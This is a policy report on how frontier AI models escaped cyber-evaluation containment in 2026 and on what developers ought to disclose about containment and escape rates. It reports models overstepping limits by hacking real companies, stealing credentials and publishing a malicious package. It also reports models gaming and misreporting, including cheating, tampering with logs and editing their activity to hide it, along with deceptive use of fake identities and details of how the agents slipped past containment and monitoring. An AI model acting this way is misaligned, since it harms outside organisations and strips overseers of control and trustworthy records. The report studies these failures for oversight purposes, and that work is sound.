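# Disclosing and verifying the containment of frontier AI models in cybersecurity evaluations

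## Cyber evaluations and the claims made about their containment

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before releasing a model, and so does the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The model under test gets working tools and real software to attack, so testers need technical measures, called containment, to keep it away from everything else. In 2026, containment failed at several developers, and models under test entered the systems of outside organisations. In the best-known case, in July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

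Outsiders cannot observe these tests, so they depend largely on what the developer tells them. A containment claim is a developer's statement about how a test was contained, how often containment failed, or what happened when it did.

### Why developers run these tests

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the attack explains that the company measures a model's abilities before release to decide which safeguards the model needs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that completes a task has shown it can do it, so the result is a lower bound on the model's abilities. A failure proves much less, since the model may have lacked time, tools or clear instructions. Developers who want to know the worst a model can do therefore give it plenty of time and good tools and remove whatever might hold it back. This makes the result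 more informative, but it also makes the model more dangerous to run on the company's machines.

### One run of ExploitGym

ExploitGym is the test that OpenAI's models were taking in July. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) introduced it two months earlier in *ExploitGym*. Academic researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere designed it, and co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and access to models. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Z.AI among its users. The test has 898 tasks, each built on a real flaw that the software's maintainers have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel.

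A run is one attempt by one AI agent at one task. The agent is a model joined to software that lets it execute commands, edit files and use other tools over many steps. At the start, the agent receives the source code of the vulnerable program, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, which makes the program execute code that the attacker has no right to run.

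The agent works inside a container, a walled-off software environment on a larger machine. The vulnerable program runs in a separate environment, which the agent can contact over an internal network and reset to a clean state. That environment holds a flag, a secret string that the test generates afresh and that no legitimate user can read. Submitting the right string shows that the agent broke in. In the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, each agent had two hours per task, and successful runs of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, averaged about 50 minutes and 257 calls to the model.

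In one example, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line script that produced only a harmless error in the normal build of the JavaScript engine. It worked out the cause of the error and found that it could make the engine read memory it should not read. From there it gained control of the program step by step, then sent the finished exploit to the target, which returned the flag. The researchers had switched off several defences that a real browser has, and GPT-5.4 failed when those defences were on.

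A model gets credit for a captured flag only if a second AI agent, the judge, reads the transcript (the full record of the run) and decides that the exploit used the flaw in the task rather than some easier route. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags and got credit for 120 tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and got credit for 157. Human experts also labelled 58 of the transcripts. Of the two judges compared with them, one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

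So the designers expected shortcuts. Jingxuan He, one of them, told Doan and Anderson that models had cheated before but had stayed within the sandbox (the sealed test environment) and the files provided. The judge helps keep the score valid but does not monitor the sandbox's boundary. It examines runs that captured a flag to determine which flaw the agent used, so this scoring procedure would not detect an agent that got onto the internet and did something there without capturing a flag.

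Some runs also give an agent a lot of time when there is no legitimate solution to find. Wang and colleagues warn that some of the flaws may not be exploitable, and OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any of its models. The company considers these unsolved tasks a significant reason why its agents began probing their surroundings.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

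A commercial model normally has two protections against misuse for hacking. It is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters, or classifiers, check the traffic and block what looks dangerous. Both interfere with measuring what the model can do. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 went from 120 solved tasks to none. The filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent had used a single tool, and in the rest it never got past initial exploration. That result doesn't show what the model could do for somebody who had found a way round the filters, which is what the developer needs to know.

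Refusals are harder to remove, because they are part of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic's access programmes for the researchers lifted only the filters, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks. For its own tests in July, OpenAI used models with reduced refusals as well. *Thinking Outside the Box*, by aicentral, calls this standard practice when testing a model's maximum capability.

However, much of what spoils the measurement also keeps a model within bounds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often its models compromise systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its baseline when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial coding product instead of the bare instructions it uses for research models. The figure is OpenAI's own and concerns instructions and software more than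 filters, but it suggests that an ordinary test setup leaves out a lot that would restrain a model.

With those protections gone, testers have to rely mainly on containment. Telling the agent where it may not go is no substitute, according to Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, who said in TechTarget that "instruction is not containment". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in *Securing AI testing environments*, likewise cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

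### What containment consists of

The innermost layer of containment is a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the core of its operating system with the host computer, while a virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, which usually makes it harder to escape. Before July, OpenAI gave each run its own container. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk work.

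In the setup of Wang and colleagues, all outgoing network traffic passes through a proxy. The proxy allows connections to the public Ubuntu and Python package repositories and to the sources of the tools for building the JavaScript engine. It blocks everything else, partly for security and partly so that agents cannot look up the answers.

OpenAI's containers were instead supposed to fetch packages from an internal mirror, a server on OpenAI's own network running a product called Artifactory. This is tighter in one respect than allowing a list of outside addresses, because no agent has to contact a public site. But the mirror had an internet connection that the containers lacked, and many runs shared it. A shared service like this can give agents a way out and a place to leave things for agents in other runs, and OpenAI's mirror gave them both.

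Credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a service, determine how far an agent can get once it has reached a system. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the mirror. The Australian guidance recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that go a little further. Under these practices, testers use infrastructure once and discard it, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

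Containment also depends on monitoring a run and being able to stop it. Monitoring can cover network traffic, changes on the host machine, and the agent's written reasoning, which a second model can scan for signs of trouble. It helps contain the agent only if somebody acts on the alarm. Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the attack, staff should hear of a worrying event within 30 minutes and pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

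The settings of all these measures make up the containment configuration, which differs from test to test within one company. Some workloads in OpenAI's research environment were meant to have no internet access, while others could install packages or read web pages through a controlled cache.

### Why a useful test has openings

An agent that cannot install ordinary software is a poor model of an attacker, so sealing the environment completely makes an evaluation less realistic. In a July test, AISI went much further than allowing package installation and gave agents live internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that this mirrored the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used the access against real targets, and AISI has since tightened it.

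Some of this realism is unnecessary. In October OpenAI replaced the live internet with stored web pages for training its most advanced models, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports its view that "most evaluation" can do without the live internet too. OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and it considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. But the logging that lets staff monitor a run can also give a model a way out. When OpenAI had its own agents attack the remaining services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one, which gave them some limited form of internet access, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks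 internet access over security risks* recounts.

For this reason the word "isolated" conveys little without a list of the openings and of what lies behind each.

### Three kinds of containment claim

Some claims describe how the developer built the test. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment" whose network access extended only to installing packages through an internal service. A week later it added that the environment had given the models no direct internet access. Nothing published since contradicts the second statement, but it covers only "direct" access, and the models reached the internet indirectly through that internal service, a package mirror.

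To check a claim of this kind, an outsider would need the configuration used for that test on that day: which services the container could reach, what those services could reach in turn, and which credentials had been left within reach. Even that would not have been enough in July, because the agents used a previously unknown flaw in the mirror software that the configuration files would not have revealed. Somebody also has to try to break out, and to try again later, since OpenAI itself observes that such environments change quickly and that gaps open by accident.

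Other claims concern how often escapes happen. AISI's claim about its July test is unusually complete. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran a single evaluation 122 times across seven models, and that in 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent acted on the live internet against real targets. AISI counted 19 such actions. The agents broke no barrier to reach the internet, because AISI had left it open to them. These runs still count as escapes, because an escape is a run in which the model reaches a system or network outside the test's permitted scope, whether it broke a barrier or the barrier was missing.

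On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. A lawsuit against OpenAI by California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither count comes with a total number of runs. The figure of 80 also comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, and it may well count different things from OpenAI's statement.

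An escape rate needs a definition of what counts as an escape, the number of runs, and a search through all the transcripts and network logs, including those that set off no alarm. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs again with improved methods and discovered, among other things, that agents had in rare cases already improvised channels to each other during training. Readers cannot tell from a low count alone whether there were few escapes or the search was weak.

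The remaining kind of claim is an account of a particular incident, covering what the agents did, how they got out, what they touched and when staff noticed. The evidence for it is transcripts, system logs and preserved copies of the affected machines. Records from the affected organisation are especially valuable because the developer does not control them. Transcripts need some care as evidence, since OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders. OpenAI also makes the checkable claim that none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of the models' tool use affected the logs available to its graders and monitors.

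Good evidence for one kind of claim gives little support to the others. A full and honest account of one escape doesn't show how often models escape, and a low escape rate under last month's configuration may not hold for the next model.

### Disclosing, reporting and verifying

Disclosure means making information public. Reporting means giving it to an authority, which may keep it confidential. Verification means someone independent of the developer checks whether a claim is true. Any of these can happen without the others, and they are easy to confuse.

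In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published a long technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own findings. These findings did not independently confirm OpenAI's report. Redwood Research stated that the investigators had not seen the report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI did engage CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but as one of the experts assisting OpenAI's lawyers, CrowdStrike was working for the company.

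The first question is what developers should disclose about how they contain cyber evaluations and how often containment fails, and whether the law should require them to disclose it. The second is who, independent of the developer, should check what they disclose. The answers depend on each other, because a verifier can do little with a phrase like "highly isolated" until the developer has said what it means.

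## How the escapes of 2026 became known

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The public learned of most of that year's escapes over the next three months. Several had happened long before the July discovery without anyone noticing.

### The record before July

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, resulted from a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. As part of this work, METR collected cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them. METR took 18 from its own tests and used an AI agent to find 24 in public documents. Companies in the assessment shared the other two anonymously.

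METR graded each case by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its task and by what it had done to hide this. In 25 cases, the agent had to some degree both knowingly overstepped its task and acted to hide it. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it.

The 44 cases include any knowing overstep, not just escapes, and METR believes that most of those from public documents occurred in ordinary use. The list is also incomplete. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but kept only those that looked most interesting on a quick review, and it left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which report on a model's tests at release, and three come from a single OpenAI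 blog post. None come from Google's or Meta's public documents, which probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their models behave.

METR cautioned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught. At least one serious incident had gone unnoticed for months. In January, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cyber evaluation, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

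### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It did not identify whose agent this was. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM, a Chinese model.

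OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research network, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package mirror in its evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this exchange is how OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

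The discovery was partly luck. The alarm of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI states that its models' attacks on that infrastructure played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without the alarm, Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the name of the mirror, but probably more slowly.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice. Its agents first reached the internet through the mirror on 26 May, and around that time an internal team saw an agent with internet access it should not have had. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training workload created material on Hugging Face's platform using credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but it was also an escape. The company published its report describing it three months later.

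On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the mirror to pass messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the mirror, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and told the mirror's maker about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

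Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. The details of May and June come from OpenAI itself, because it had asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports.

The published accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's later technical account describes a campaign of four and a half days and about 17,600 actions, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face* (2026). If that campaign ended on 13 July, it would have started around 9 July. OpenAI says that agents broke into another company's application on 9 July and later used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI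 and Hugging Face may simply have started counting at different points.

The number of organisations affected is harder to settle. OpenAI's first statement concerned Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that an update added limited use of four accounts on outside services. The August report describes attacks on Hugging Face and "one other service", and gives details about two further parties. According to the report, the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and stashed files in a user's account on an unnamed storage service. These figures mix accounts, customers and companies, so they can all be correct but cannot be added up. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as each correction is dated.

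Accounts also differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents were looking for models, datasets and solutions that might help with their tasks. But they also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. A search for test answers could have extended that far, but that description doesn't convey what Hugging Face lost.

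### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. It found suspicious ones the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it informed the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company in whose test environment the incidents had occurred. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

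In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online, and neither company knew this.

Anthropic considers an incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious in its impact. In four runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it recognised at some point that the company was real but continued the attack.

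Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the application was real.

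Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected anything. The three are the organisations whose infrastructure a model broke into, and don't include the owners of the other systems that ran the package.

The search covered 141,006 runs and found six that escaped, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often models escape when containment fails. The total consists of runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the July post does not give the number that ran in a misconfigured environment. If only a few hundred did, the escape rate among them would be much higher.

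The search also missed a case because the AI agents reviewing the transcripts overlooked another set of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. They included the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's summary, that model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

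Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents, which now comprised seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published the results in September.

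The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first search, although it still depends on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models. Anthropic reports that new monitors it tested, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The wider search did find that incident again.

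Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, a detail missing from the July post.

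### Meta and Google

Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. Irregular says it notified all affected developers in late July. Anthropic had informed Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's search probably prompted the warning to the others.

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet and hacked a company. Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). One of Mann's sources said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular denied any "sandbox escape" and called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, in a statement carried by The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked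 another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

Meta would not tell NPR (2026) more about what its model had done, so the claim about changes to the victim's systems depends on one anonymous source. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) cited Reuters in its 7 August letter to Meta about the incident.

Google took longer to disclose its case. In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular. As with Opus 4.7, the fictional target shared its name with a real business, and somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake. Irregular told Google in late July. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The newspaper published its story on 18 September.

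Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but it declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini. It considered disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look for flaws, and these three had not done so.

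TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular maintained the Gemini case "does not represent a materially separate incident". That may fairly describe the fault in the test environment, but no earlier disclosure had mentioned the three companies whose systems Gemini entered. TechRadar also suggests that Gemini may have been the first model to escape a test, but Anthropic's cases from January and April were earlier.

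There may be more to learn about Irregular's tests. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* lists OpenAI among the companies that disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular. Dubach notes that OpenAI described an incident involving Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI discovered its own case while the evaluation was still running. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. AISI informed GitHub before publishing its report, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts*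 (Anthropic, 2026) dates to 4 August.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough figures to break down the overall rate of 10 runs in 122 by model. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs. So Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The numbers are small, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, but the average still hides large differences between models.

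That agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Like Hugging Face, the maintainer had spotted something wrong, but would have had no easy way to know that it came from a government test.

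AISI acknowledges that it detected the activity after the fact, through general security monitoring, and had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before the alarm.

Anthropic later reviewed the case as well. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company disclosed on 23 October that Mythos 5 had been very difficult to turn away from the attack, even when Anthropic told the model it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

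### Cases from the autumn

On 28 September, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts were crude and apparently failed. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, but it found them consistent with other activity it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents reached the internet from 26 May and again in early June, which fits the dates of the attempts but does not prove the connection. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings. The Canadian government said there was no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

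On 9 October, Anthropic publicly disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website 83 days earlier, on 18 July. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, so this was not a cyber evaluation. The website's operators marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

In the latest case, which did not involve a large developer, a security researcher was testing an AI hacking tool called ARTEX when it got into the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company, and copied customer data. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the bulk download had ended. The researcher then came forward,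 said it had been an accident and reported having deleted the data. WorkOS and an independent forensic firm confirmed from the technical evidence that the tool was responsible. How it got out of its test environment has not been made public.

### How long it took

The table gives the dates for each case. The last column shows the time from the start of the event to the first public statement that connected it with the developer or tester. For the Canadian case, it shows the time to Transluce's report.

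| Case | Event | Developer or tester knew | Victim knew | Public knew | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July; source on 20 July | 16 July; source on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three) | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
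| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | No date given | September | Anthropic | 7 to 9 months |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Late July | No date given | 5 August | Apparently Irregular; press made it public | Unknown |
| Google | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | Irregular; press made it public | About 4 months |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August | 4 August | AISI | 10 days |
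| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Link to OpenAI unconfirmed | 28 September | 28 September | Transluce | 123 days |
| WorkOS | From 25 October | No date given | 30 October | November | WorkOS, then the researcher | 1 to 5 weeks |

Fewer dates are available for when authorities were informed. Google informed federal authorities but did not say when. In its July post, Anthropic said it had informed Irregular, the affected organisations and the registry's operators, but it mentioned no authority. AISI is itself part of the government.

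Most of the long delays occurred because nobody had noticed the incident. Anthropic's April incident went undetected for about three months, and the company published within six days of finding it. AISI published seven days after discovery. OpenAI published one day after it made the connection between its agents and Hugging Face, but 24 days after the alarm of 27 June. Google is the clear exception, because about seven weeks passed between Irregular's warning and the newspaper story. A disclosure deadline that starts at discovery would have made that case public sooner, but it would not have reduced the months-long delay before anyone looked.

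### Which cases might have stayed unknown

The cases from Irregular's tests are the most likely to have stayed unknown. No alarm went off at Anthropic or Irregular, and neither of the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed an intrusion. Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI published after its inquiries led back to an attack that Hugging Face had already detected. If Hugging Face had missed that attack, Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to search then, and Irregular might not have warned Google and Meta. Google saw no need to disclose its case even after learning of it.

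AISI would probably have found its case anyway, since its own monitoring detected it. WorkOS noticed the theft on its own, but if the researcher had said nothing, it might have been recorded as an ordinary data breach. The same could have happened to Hugging Face. Victims can often tell that somebody has broken in, but the tester has the transcript showing that it was a test.

The known cases over-represent escapes that disturbed something, such as by slowing a server or producing odd traffic, and organisations that searched their old records. How many less noticeable escapes remain unknown depends on how thoroughly other organisations search theirs. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

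## What a containment disclosure would have to contain

In June 2026, Anthropic could have stated in good faith that it knew of no escapes from its cyber evaluations. Its models had broken into outside systems in January and April, but nobody at the company had noticed. A bare statement of "no escapes" may mean that containment held, that there were few runs, that the developer defined an escape narrowly, or that nobody looked.

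To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how the developer set up the test, what the model was free to do, who monitored it, and how the developer reached its count.

### The environment and its connections

A developer should name who built the test environment and who ran it. Irregular built the environments for all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. When companies split the work, each may assume that the other has checked the connections, so the developer should also state who tested them and when. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Naming the builder also helps other developers, because the builder's other customers may have the same fault, as Meta and Google did.

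Each outside connection needs an entry with its purpose, what it gives access to, and whether the tester opened it deliberately. An accidental opening means the tester did not know its own configuration, whereas a deliberate one reflects a judgement about risk that readers can dispute. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The entry should therefore include the date the tester last reviewed the decision.

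A test also has two boundaries, one with the tester's other systems and one with the outside world. A disclosure needs a separate entry for the second, because it is easy to describe only the first. AISI maintains that its July case was not a sandbox escape, because the agents stayed inside virtual machines isolated from its other systems. Anthropic likewise ran its evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. These arrangements protected the testers, but not the companies and software maintainers whom the models attacked over the internet.

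The developer should also list every service that more than one run could use, such as a package mirror, a cache or a shared account. Readers can then judge whether one agent's discovery could spread to agents in other runs, and whether the runs are statistically independent.

### The model and its instructions

"Safeguards off" can describe quite different models. In Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training, and OpenAI's July tests used models with reduced refusals. An escape reflects worse on a model that still has its safety training.

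The list of missing safeguards also helps a reader judge how far a result applies to the released product. Anthropic tested its safeguards against its three main incidents and found that the cyber classifiers of a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products like Claude Code would have blocked two.

A disclosure would also have to include the exact wording of what the developer told the model about its isolation. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. AISI gave its agents internet access without specifically telling them not to use it against real people. The wording lets a reader judge whether an agent disobeyed an instruction, relied on a false statement, or never received an instruction. It may also change what the model does.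 When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued the attack much less often.

However, a model can learn things nobody told it. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and took some steps to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who its operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

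Readers also need to know whether the agents could solve their tasks legitimately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. These flaws don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents that had all the necessary instructions also went out of bounds.

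The developer should state how many tasks have a known solution and how it scored them. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive that the reports on the Hugging Face attack describe the task prompt and the scoring incentives without releasing either.

### Who watches and how fast they can act

AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of the alarm, but the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun three days before the stop. A disclosure that gave only the time from alarm to stop would be accurate but quite misleading, so developers should also report the time from the first unsanctioned action to the alarm.

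Even an hour's delay in catching a model's actions can be too long, since 15 real systems ran Mythos 5's malicious package in about that time. It therefore matters whether monitoring happens during the evaluation and whether it can block an action without waiting for a person. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours from its incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it tested the monitors.

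A developer could also state the share of running time during which monitoring was active, to address doubts about whether it was switched off. Casar refers to reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier OpenAI tests, and he writes that no OpenAI document has confirmed or denied them.

### Counting runs, attempts, escapes and harm

Developers should report the number of runs for each model and configuration, since an escape rate cannot be calculated without it. They should also report how long the runs lasted. The Anthropic runs in which a model escaped each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, while the main ExploitGym experiments allowed two hours per task. An agent has much more opportunity to find a way out in 100 long runs than in 100 short ones. It may also be more capable in long runs, since AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing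 resources changes its measured capability.

A disclosure would also have to define an escape. Anthropic's July count covers runs in which a model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, so it would exclude a run in which a model reached the internet and scanned real computers without getting in. AISI counted distinct actions beyond the scope of the test, and its findings include attempts to deceive people as well as attempts to break into systems.

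The unit of counting also matters, because a developer that reported only one figure could choose the smallest of several correct ones. Anthropic's July cases can be counted as three incidents, six runs, or three organisations whose infrastructure a model entered. But 15 systems ran the malicious package, and one model scanned about 9,000 targets.

Failed escape attempts are worth counting because escapes are rare, so most evidence about containment comes from agents that tested a barrier and did not get through. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating need not involve leaving the test environment, but a developer that reports no attempts of any kind in a large test probably did not search thoroughly.

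The count should include near misses for the same reason. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to them.

A disclosure would have to list what the agents accessed, copied, changed or deleted, which affected parties the tester contacted, and whether those parties agree with the tester's assessment of harm. AISI, for example, found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that some actions had a limited real-world effect. Readers can judge such a statement only if they have these details.

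### What zero escapes can rule out

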